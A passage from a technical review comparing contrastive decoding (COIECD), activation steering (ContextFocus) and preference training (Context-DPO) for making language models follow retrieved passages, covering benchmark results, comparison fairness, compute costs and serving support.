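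None of these studies tests a vector that favors the passage by giving the model matched true and false passages and scoring both sets of answers against the truth. Lai and Huang's FutureBench shows why the pairing matters, though it tests prompts instead of steering. When the prompt asked GPT-5.1 to check the passage, the model accepted the false passage but declined to answer from the true one on 186 questions. When the prompt instead warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, it answered 184 of those questions correctly with both passages. Testing a steering vector the same way would show how many correct answers it gains from true passages and how many it loses to false ones.

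## The three methods compared on the same models

In the paper that introduced ContextFocus, Anand and colleagues tested it against COIECD and Context-DPO on the same models and questions. With a plain prompt, ContextFocus and Context-DPO each had the highest context-answer rate in three of the six tests, but with the opinion-and-instruction prompt, Context-DPO had the highest in all six. COIECD scored below both every time. No other study seems to include all three, but several compare two of the families. In those studies, Context-DPO mostly does better than COIECD on ConFiQA, while the order varies more on other questions.

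### What each method adds to a prediction

One of Anand and colleagues' example passages wrongly credits John Williams, rather than James Horner, with the score of the 1997 film *Titanic*. Without any of the three methods, Llama-3.1-8B names Horner, "not John Williams, as mentioned in the context". The methods are meant, in different ways, to make the model write "John" where it would otherwise write "James".

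| Method | Score of the next token | What favors "John" |
|---|---|---|
| COIECD (flagged tokens) | log p_ctx + alpha (log p_ctx − log p_pri) | comparison with a second run that lacks this passage |
| ContextFocus | log p_ctx, computed after adding m × v to the residual stream | the model's own reading of the passage, which the vector strengthens |
| Context-DPO | log p_ctx + G | changed weights |

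COIECD recomputes its difference at every token, and the difference is large for "John" because this passage names John Williams. ContextFocus adds an average difference from 1,501 other passages. That average doesn't contain Williams's name, so the attention heads still have to retrieve it from the text. For Context-DPO, G is the gain log π − log π_ref from the DPO loss, here for a single token. Generation doesn't require computing G because training has built it into the weights.

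COIECD can promote "John" only if the untreated model already gives it more than a quarter of the top token's probability. The other two methods have no such cutoff and can change an answer even when the model is confident in it. ContextFocus applies the same steering to every prompt, while a trained model can respond differently to different prompts if its training data include examples that call for different responses.

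DPO may work largely by strengthening a mechanism the model already has, which steering can also act on. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) computed a steering direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by averaging its residual stream over questions where it followed the passage and subtracting the average over questions where it answered from memory. They then trained the model with DPO on ConFiQA pairs. When they subtracted the direction from the trained model's activations, it gave the passage's answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Part of this drop is general damage, because the share of responses that didn't settle on either answer also rose, from 27% to 41%. But seven of the eight attention heads that most affected the choice between passage and memory before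 training were still among the top eight afterwards.

### Results on ConFiQA

Anand and colleagues used 1,500 questions from each ConFiQA subset. Each table cell gives Ps in percent, with the reluctance ratio in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Method | QA | MR subset | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | Untreated | 35.3 (47.8) | 30.2 (51.8) | 12.5 (58.0) |
| | COIECD | 35.5 (47.9) | 34.1 (46.0) | 14.8 (57.2) |
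| | Context-DPO | 58.4 (24.2) | 57.5 (27.0) | 46.3 (27.1) |
| | ContextFocus | 70.9 (11.6) | 54.5 (22.8) | 53.3 (16.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion-and-instruction | Untreated | 70.4 (17.9) | 36.9 (39.8) | 30.0 (38.2) |
| | COIECD | 69.7 (17.0) | 41.9 (37.0) | 36.6 (32.4) |
| | Context-DPO | 81.1 (9.9) | 59.8 (25.7) | 59.1 (22.7) |
| | ContextFocus | 77.5 (8.9) | 48.9 (23.3) | 48.6 (17.4) |
| Mistral-7B, plain | Untreated | 58.9 (28.0) | 29.3 (48.7) | 19.7 (49.6) |
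| | COIECD | 62.1 (26.0) | 32.9 (47.4) | 25.9 (41.5) |
| | Context-DPO | 72.9 (15.5) | 42.2 (36.6) | 32.9 (36.0) |
| | ContextFocus | 67.8 (19.8) | 40.5 (37.2) | 35.1 (35.5) |
| Mistral-7B, opinion-and-instruction | Untreated | 66.3 (19.0) | 42.0 (36.0) | 37.1 (31.0) |
| | COIECD | 71.0 (16.4) | 45.0 (33.2) | 42.5 (27.9) |
| | Context-DPO | 77.4 (11.6) | 57.3 (27.2) | 56.9 (23.2) |
| | ContextFocus | 75.1 (13.3) | 51.4 (29.3) | 50.6 (23.5) |

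With 1,500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A gap of up to about 3 points could therefore easily be due to chance, so only three of the six plain-prompt tests have a clear winner. ContextFocus beat Context-DPO by 12.5 points on Llama's QA questions and by 7.1 on its MC questions, and Context-DPO won by 5.1 on Mistral's QA questions. With the longer prompt, Context-DPO led by 2.3 to 10.9 points, and only the smallest lead, on Mistral's QA questions, could easily be due to chance.

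### The prompt does much of the work

The longer prompt alone raises untreated Llama's score on QA to 70.4%, half a point below steering with the plain prompt. On Mistral, the prompt alone and steering alone are within 2 points of each other on all three subsets. Anand and colleagues' claim that ContextFocus has a higher Ps than prompting on every dataset holds only when the steered model also gets the longer prompt. Steering alone clearly beats the prompt alone only for Llama on multi-hop questions, where it scores 54.5% against 36.9% on the MR subset and 53.3% against 30.0% on MC.

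When the untreated baseline and all three methods use the longer prompt, Context-DPO adds an average of 20.9 points on Llama and 15.4 on Mistral. ContextFocus adds 12.6 and 10.6, and COIECD adds 3.6 and 4.4.

The prompt improved Context-DPO's score in every test, by 2 to 24 points. It also raised the steered Mistral model's score on all three subsets. For the steered Llama model, it raised the score on QA but lowered it from 54.5% to 48.9% on MR and from 53.3% to 48.6% on MC.

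Combining the longer prompt with ContextFocus's vector may steer Llama too strongly. The vector comes partly from an instruction to use the passage, so the two probably move the residual stream in similar directions. Anand and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 in both settings, and a smaller one might work better with the longer prompt. With the better prompt for each method, Context-DPO still leads on Llama by 3.5 points on QA, 5.3 on the MR subset and 5.8 on MC.

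### Responses that match neither answer

With the longer prompt, ContextFocus has a lower (better) reluctance ratio than Context-DPO on all three Llama subsets, although Context-DPO follows the passage more often on all three. This is possible because the ratio excludes responses that match neither the passage's answer nor the memorized one. On the MC subset, ContextFocus gives the passage's answer to 48.6% of the questions and the memorized answer to 10.3%, which leaves about 41% that match neither. For Context-DPO, the rates are 59.1% and 17.3%, which leaves about 24%. ContextFocus therefore has the better ratio (17.4% against 22.7%) even though it follows the passage 10.5 percentage points less often.

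Anand and colleagues don't report what the unmatched responses contain. Some may mix the two sources, as can happen with the Bobby Moore question. Others may be cut-off names or statements that the answer isn't in the passage. This is worth checking because a model that mixes sources needs a different remedy from one that stops too early.

Gupta and Gupta warn against using such ratios for steered models. In one of their tests, scoring only the responses that settled on one of the two answers changed the estimated effect of an intervention by a factor of four. They fix the set of questions before intervening and divide by the total number of questions, as Ps does.

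Ps may still be more accurate for some families than for others. Gupta and Gupta found that string matching agreed with a language-model judge on about 73% of responses produced without an intervention and 58% of those produced with one. Responses with an intervention often mentioned an answer without committing to it. If ContextFocus has the same effect, its Ps includes some responses that a reader would not count as following the passage.

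### How fair is the comparison?

The comparison comes from the ContextFocus paper, which tunes the layer and multiplier of its own method. It runs the published code for COIECD and Context-DPO with adapted prompts and reports no tuning for either.

Context-DPO also had an advantage, because it was trained on 13,500 ConFiQA examples and the test questions come from the same pipeline. ContextFocus's steering vector was built from NQ-Swap. Steering's wins on Llama depend on that choice, since the vector built from ConFiQA lost to Context-DPO on all three subsets.

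Bi and colleagues published Context-DPO results for slightly older versions of both models, which provide a check on the re-run. On Llama, training added an average of 28 points in both papers. On Mistral, it added 33 points in the original and only 13 in the re-run. The newer Mistral model had less room to improve because it started with higher scores, but it also ended with lower ones. The training settings may have suited it poorly, in which case Context-DPO can do better on Mistral than the table shows.

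Every test passage is false and contains the answer, so the comparison leaves out ordinary passages and passages that lack the answer.

### Why did COIECD gain so little on Llama?

On Llama's QA questions, COIECD raised Ps by 0.2 points with the plain prompt and lowered it by 0.7 points with the longer one. It raised Ps by 2.3 to 6.6 points in each of the other ten tests. The cutoff in its conflict test probably explains some of this difference.

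Llama's habit of correcting the passage may matter too. One passage describes the basketball player Kyle Korver as a center, and the untreated model replies that he "is actually a skilled shooting guard". The contrast raises the weight of any word that the passage makes more likely, including words like "actually", which are rare when there is no passage to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Kyle Korver is" the passage lowers the probability of "a" from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises that of "actually" from 0.001 to 0.30. Ordinary decoding writes "a" and may go on to give the passage's answer. At alpha = 1, "a" has a weight of 0.60² / 0.80 = 0.45 and "actually" has a weight of 0.30² / 0.001 = 90, so COIECD starts a correction.

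Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but the response lengths fit it. COIECD lengthened Llama's average response from 31.2 to 36.1 tokens and hardly changed Mistral's. On Mistral's QA questions, COIECD did gain 3 to 5 points. Counting the corrections with and without COIECD would show whether the explanation is right.

Other studies found much larger gains on the same benchmark. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B with a prompt containing only the passage, the question and the letter A for the answer. On QA questions, COIECD raised the share of passage-based answers from 26.2% to 71.7%. Ending the prompt this way makes the model more likely to begin with the answer itself and less likely to add a correction. The settings may also have differed. Neither paper states the contrast strength it used for COIECD, and Lee and colleagues got most of their gain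 from doubling it.

COIECD's effect varies between datasets, even for the same model. In *FaithfulRAG* (2025), it changed Qwen2.5-7B's score by +9.2, +0.1, −5.5 and +2.5 points on four datasets. In *SFAD* (2026), which tested multi-sentence answers, it raised Qwen3-14B's faithfulness score by 2 to 5 points on three datasets.

*FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that COIECD gained 12.6 points on NQ-Swap with Llama-3-8B, but this result is best set aside because the paper's COIECD figures appear to have been calculated from those for CAD and AdaCAD. On that test, COIECD's score of 82.77% lies exactly 45% of the way from CAD's 81.57% to AdaCAD's 84.23%. The same is true of its score for following the passage on all three datasets with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, while its exact match and F1 scores always lie 55% of the way. All 27 figures fit this pattern to within 0.01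 points, which would not happen if the three decoders had been run separately.

### Context-DPO against COIECD in other studies

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also compared COIECD and Context-DPO on ConFiQA, with Context-DPO again trained on 13,500 examples from the benchmark. The table shows the paper's exact-match scores beside Huang and colleagues' context recall, a measure similar to Ps. Each cell lists the percentages for the QA, MR and MC subsets.

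| Study and model | Untreated | COIECD | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 26.2 / 14.9 / 4.5 | 71.7 / 53.4 / 57.1 | 81.8 / 58.9 / 58.2 |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 / 41.3 / 22.5 | 60.1 / 43.3 / 24.0 | 76.7 / 66.9 / 67.7 |
| Same study, Mistral-7B | 44.0 / 21.5 / 12.5 | 45.1 / 26.3 / 14.5 | 52.7 / 31.9 / 28.3 |
| Same study, Qwen3-8B | 64.2 / 55.1 / 50.2 | 73.6 / 63.8 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 55.0 / 50.1 |

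Context-DPO leads in the first three rows, as it did in Anand and colleagues' test. The order reverses on Qwen3-8B, probably because something went wrong with the training. The trained model's scores on five test sets are all within 0.3 points of the untreated model's, which suggests that training hardly changed it. Two other training methods raised the same model's exact match on QA to more than 83% with the same data. Gupta and Gupta also got large gains from DPO on three sizes of Qwen2.5, so DPO can work on Qwen models.

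Context-DPO's advantage almost disappeared when *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* tested it outside ConFiQA. On a version of SQuAD with altered facts, Context-DPO changed exact match by no more than 0.2 points on Llama and Mistral, while COIECD raised it by 4.3 points on Llama and 2.2 on Mistral. On FaithEval, Context-DPO raised Llama's score by 0.6 points and lowered Mistral's by 5.9, while COIECD lowered Llama's by 11.8 and Mistral's by 8.2.

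Gupta and Gupta found a similar gap. They measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the passage's answer rather than the original one, counting only responses that gave one of the two (100% minus the reluctance ratio). After DPO on ConFiQA pairs, this rose from 58.6% to 96.4% on ConFiQA's QA questions but only from 55.8% to 64.6% on CounterFact. On unaltered HotpotQA questions, the training did not change Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 9.5 points.

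Preference pairs built from varied, natural passages may generalize better than pairs built from ConFiQA's templates. Huang and colleagues trained on pairs from six ordinary question-answering datasets, with the dataset's answer as the preferred response and the model's own mistaken answer as the rejected one. Their model reached 81.8% on ConFiQA's QA questions without training on ConFiQA.

### Real passages that correct the model

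Huang and colleagues also built a benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, which pairs real passages with questions that the model answers wrongly from memory. They asked Llama-3-8B each question five times without a passage and kept the questions to which it gave the same answer at least three times. From these, they kept only the questions for which two other language models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, both judged that this answer conflicted with the passage. The table gives context recall in percent.

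| Source of the questions | Untreated | Opinion-and-instruction prompt | COIECD | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 47.8 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 67.2 |
| Natural Questions | 53.1 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.3 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| SearchQA | 66.8 | 52.3 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 64.1 |
| SQuAD | 77.9 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 58.7 |
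| Average | 63.4 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The differences between methods are much smaller here than on ConFiQA. Context-DPO gains 2.2 points on average and COIECD loses half a point. The opinion-and-instruction prompt, which was very effective on ConFiQA, lowers the score on all six sets. Evidently, how well a method makes a model repeat an invented fact is a poor predictor of how well it helps the model accept a true correction.

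COIECD beats Context-DPO on SearchQA and TriviaQA, where Context-DPO scores below the untreated model. On SearchQA, Context-DPO cut the rate of memorized answers from 10.6% to 5.6%, but it also made answers from the passage rarer. The improvement in the reluctance ratio, from 13.6% to 8.1%, is therefore misleading again.

SFT did slightly better than Context-DPO on average and about the same on ConFiQA. This supports the suspicion that Bi and colleagues' SFT run was too weak, and that much of Context-DPO's advantage over the other families of methods comes from training in general rather than from preference pairs.

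CoFaithfulQA doesn't include activation steering, but Huang and colleagues' method contains a related step, which switches off the MLPs in eight layers where they are unusually active during unfaithful answers. This step alone, without any training, averaged 68.6%, above Context-DPO. That is hard to reconcile with another of their measurements, in which the same step made the correct answer much less predictable to the model, raising perplexity from 7.4 to 46.9 even with the passage present.

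### Steering against the other two families

Gupta and Gupta compared steering with DPO on 137 CounterFact questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer from memory. Without intervention, the model gave only the passage's answer to 46.7% of them. A context-faithful prompt raised this to 55.5%, steering to 56.9% and DPO to 75.9%. Steering achieved about 35% of DPO's gain and beat the prompt by only two questions. All the answers that already followed the passage still did so under steering. Stronger steering reached 58.4%, but it changed the model's other predictions by more than the limit Gupta and Gupta had set. Their steering direction differs from ContextFocus's vector, and the model is small, but the methods rank in the same order as in Anand and colleagues' results with the longer prompt.

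Steering looks far stronger than contrastive decoding in the experiments of Zhang, Sun and colleagues. Across all three models and both datasets, SpARE corrected 43% to 70% of the answers that the models gave from memory, while CAD corrected 8% to 17%. But the researchers did not measure how many correct answers CAD spoils on questions without a conflict, where SpARE lost accuracy.

In Lou and colleagues' re-test, by contrast, the decoding method CK-PLUG beat ContextFocus on three of four models. *SI-FACT* (2025) also reports better results for decoding than for an activation method. On a set of causal-reasoning questions with conflicting passages, the unmodified model followed the passage 57.3% of the time. CAD raised this to 69.8%, while IRCAN, which strengthens individual neurons that respond to the context, reached only 57.9%. The paper's own training method scored highest, at 76.0%.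 Training beats untrained methods in most of these comparisons, but whether steering beats decoding depends on the steering method and decoder being compared.

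## What each method costs to set up and to run

COIECD needs no training but makes every answer slower. Context-DPO takes hours to train and should then run at the speed of an ordinary model. ContextFocus takes minutes to build its vector and longer to choose a layer, but adds little or nothing to the time per token. The only timings that cover all three methods come from Anand and colleagues, who used A100 GPUs.

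### Setting up

| Step | Examples | Hours | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a ContextFocus vector | 1,500 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Building a ContextFocus vector | 13,500 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
| Training Context-DPO | 1,500 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| Training Context-DPO | 13,500 | 5.58 | 1.49 |

Computing a steering vector from 1,500 examples takes 13 minutes, while training Context-DPO on its usual 13,500 takes about 25 times as long. Most of that gap comes from the number of examples. With equal numbers, training takes 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. Steering takes less time per example because the model only has to process two prompts, whereas training also requires computing weight updates.

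The 13 minutes do not include the search for the best layer. Anand and colleagues test each layer on 200 questions, which comes to 6,400 answers for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At 1.25 seconds per answer, their average for steered answers on ConFiQA, the search would take another 2.2 hours, bringing the total to about 2.4 hours, a little under half of Context-DPO's training time. Answering the questions in batches would shorten the search, and Lou and colleagues choose a layer by comparing averaged activations, which requires no answers. Training can also involve uncounted trials, since trying a different beta requires training again.

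COIECD needs only values for alpha and lambda. A team can use the recommended values without tuning, but Lee and colleagues tried five combinations on 200 development questions from each of five tasks, which takes at least 5,000 answers per model. The check is worth making, because their best combination scored 2.6 points above plain sampling on these questions and the worst, with alpha = 0.5, scored 12.6 points below it.

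### Time per answer

Anand and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to generate an answer, averaged over the three ConFiQA subsets. The last column shows the time divided by the length of the answer.

| Model | Method | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untreated | 31.2 | 1.91 | 61 |
| | COIECD | 36.1 | 5.00 | 139 |
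| | Context-DPO | 28.1 | 1.80 | 64 |
| | ContextFocus | 15.6 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | Untreated | 27.1 | 1.16 | 43 |
| | COIECD | 27.8 | 4.25 | 153 |
| | Context-DPO | 33.1 | 2.07 | 63 |
| | ContextFocus | 24.9 | 1.18 | 47 |

Steering cut Llama's time per answer by 35%, but only because it halved the length of the answers. Each token took 31% longer than without steering. On Mistral, steering shortened the answers by just 8% and saved no time.

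A fixed delay per answer explains the 31% slowdown better than the vector does, because a short answer spreads that delay over fewer tokens. The vector is unlikely to slow the model that much, since adding 4,096 numbers at one layer takes little computation compared with the billions of multiplications behind each token. On Llama, a fixed 0.59 seconds plus 42 milliseconds per token matches the measured times for both the untreated and the steered model. The same formula predicts 1.78 seconds for Context-DPO, close to the measured 1.80.

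The Mistral times don't fit this pattern. Context-DPO took 46% longer per token there than the untreated model, even though training changes the weights' values without adding computation. The software may have kept the trained changes separate from the original weights, or something else may have been using the GPU. With unexplained differences this large, the table can't show whether steering adds any time per token.

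Steering may also save less time on ordinary passages, because untreated Llama spends no words there correcting false claims.

### Two passes, three passes or 18% more tokens

Published accounts of COIECD's overhead differ widely. Yuan and colleagues say it takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding because it decodes twice. Anand and colleagues write that it makes three decoding passes. Lee and colleagues report that it processes only 1.18 times as many tokens as plain sampling.

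COIECD's equations use only p_ctx and p_pri, so two passes through the model per token are enough. Anand and colleagues don't explain what the third pass does, and it probably comes from the software they ran. Their timings don't show whether COIECD ran two passes or three, since it took 2.3 times as long per token as the untreated model on Llama and 3.6 times as long on Mistral.

Two runs give a figure of only 1.18 because Lee and colleagues count all the tokens the model processes, including the prompts, and the prompt without the passage is short. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens with the passage and 32 without it, and the answer has 5. Ordinary decoding processes 205 tokens, and COIECD processes another 37, or 18% more. The count doubles when the second prompt also contains a passage, as in some other contrastive decoders they tested. The ratio also rises with the length of the answer,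 because COIECD processes each answer token twice. With an answer of 300 tokens, the same prompts would give a ratio of 1.66.

Token counts don't predict waiting time well. A model can process a whole prompt in one run because all the tokens are known in advance, but it has to generate the answer one token per run. Each run loads the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one token as for several. In the example, COIECD processes only 18% more tokens than ordinary decoding but needs 10 runs instead of 5.

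The waiting time need not double, however, because a GPU can process both prompts together and load the weights once. Lee and colleagues found that CAD took 1.32 times as long as plain sampling on Qwen3-8B, running one question at a time. They did not time COIECD, but it needs the same two predictions and hardly any extra arithmetic, so a good implementation should take about as long. Their own method, Accept-or-Repair, processed 1.71 times as many tokens as sampling but took 1.30 times as long, partly because they timed it only on ordinary passages, where it usually keeps the first answer.

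### When training pays for itself

Context-DPO takes 5.58 hours (20,088 seconds) to train. On Llama, COIECD adds 3.09 seconds to each answer, so its total added time equals that training time after about 6,500 answers, or four and a half days at one question a minute. COIECD adds the same time per answer on Mistral, so the number of answers is the same there if training takes as long.

ContextFocus breaks even after about 260 answers, or 2,800 if the layer search takes the estimated 2.2 hours. With a faster implementation of COIECD, all these break-even points would come later. If COIECD added only 32% to Llama's 1.91 seconds, as CAD did for Qwen3-8B, Context-DPO would need about 33,000 answers to break even.

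This calculation assumes that the system answers one question at a time. Real servers process many requests together, so their capacity depends on how much space each request takes up. COIECD takes two places in the batch and keeps intermediate results for two prompts in memory, so a busy server can handle fewer users even if each waits only slightly longer.

The timings also come from research code that runs much slower than the hardware allows. An A100 can read an 8-billion-parameter model's weights, roughly 16 gigabytes, in about 8 milliseconds, but untreated Llama took 61 milliseconds per token. Faster software would shorten every time in the table, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

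The 5.58 hours don't include making the training data. A company that wanted preference pairs from its own documents would have to produce and check them, and it would have to repeat the training whenever it switched to a new model. A steering vector also has to be rebuilt for each new model, because it is specific to one model's residual stream. The break-even point compares only time, although the three methods raise the context-answer rate by different amounts.

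### What access each method needs

| Method | To set it up | For each answer |
|---|---|---|
| COIECD | test questions for choosing alpha and lambda | token probabilities with and without the passage, and control over which token comes next |
| ContextFocus | reading activations | changing activations at one layer |
| Context-DPO | changing the weights, and preference pairs | only the trained model |

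An interface that only accepts and returns text provides none of this access. Some interfaces also list the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which is almost enough for COIECD in principle, since it contrasts only the leading candidates. But the program would have to call the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without, and the passage's answer may be too unlikely in the second call to appear in the list.

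A developer who can see only a model's text output can still reword the prompt or ask again. Lee and colleagues tested a version of Accept-or-Repair that replaces contrastive decoding with a second attempt under a stricter prompt. This version needs no token probabilities on free-form questions. Overall, it used 1.56 times as many tokens as plain sampling.

Context-DPO is the only one of the three methods that a provider could offer without exposing the model's internals, by running the training itself. OpenAI has sold DPO training this way, but according to its developer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, it is closing its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Their trained models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model.

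### Turning a method on for one request

An operator may want the model to follow the passage closely when a user asks what a contract states, but not when the same user asks a general question. The serving software determines whether this requires running two separate models.

Context-DPO is the easiest method to switch on and off if developers store the training as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones untouched. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can apply an adapter only to the requests that specify it and process them alongside requests for the base model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes the overhead as minimal. Without an adapter, the service would have to keep a second full copy of the model. Adjusting the strength is less straightforward. Some programs can scale an adapter up or down, but nobody seems to have tested Context-DPO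 at half strength.

ContextFocus is easy to adjust in principle, because the multiplier is a single number and setting it to zero turns the method off. However, standard vLLM can export activations but not change them, as *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Exporting them would be enough to build a vector but not to use it. The paper's plug-in adds steering and lets each request set its own vector, layers and multiplier. The paper describes the slowdown as small but gives no figure. A second plug-in, *vLLM Lens*, also applies vectors to individual requests within a shared batch.

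Another popular program, llama.cpp, has steering built in but makes it harder to change. Debian's manual page for its server lists the steering vector and its scale as start-up options, so they apply to every request. In llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024), a user asked to be able to change them while the server is running, which is already possible for LoRA adapters. The request was still listed as open.

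COIECD is the easiest of the three methods to try in research code, but probably takes the most engineering to run on a shared server. vLLM lets developers install their own code for changing token scores. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains that the server loads this code only at start-up, but that each request can turn it on or off and pass it settings such as alpha. COIECD also needs a second prediction, made without the passage. The code receives the scores of all the requests that the server is processing at that moment, so a developer could submit the prompts with and without the passage as two requests. The two would have to stay in step and continue with the same token each time, and the documentation describes no feature for linking requests like this. The interface may also still change.
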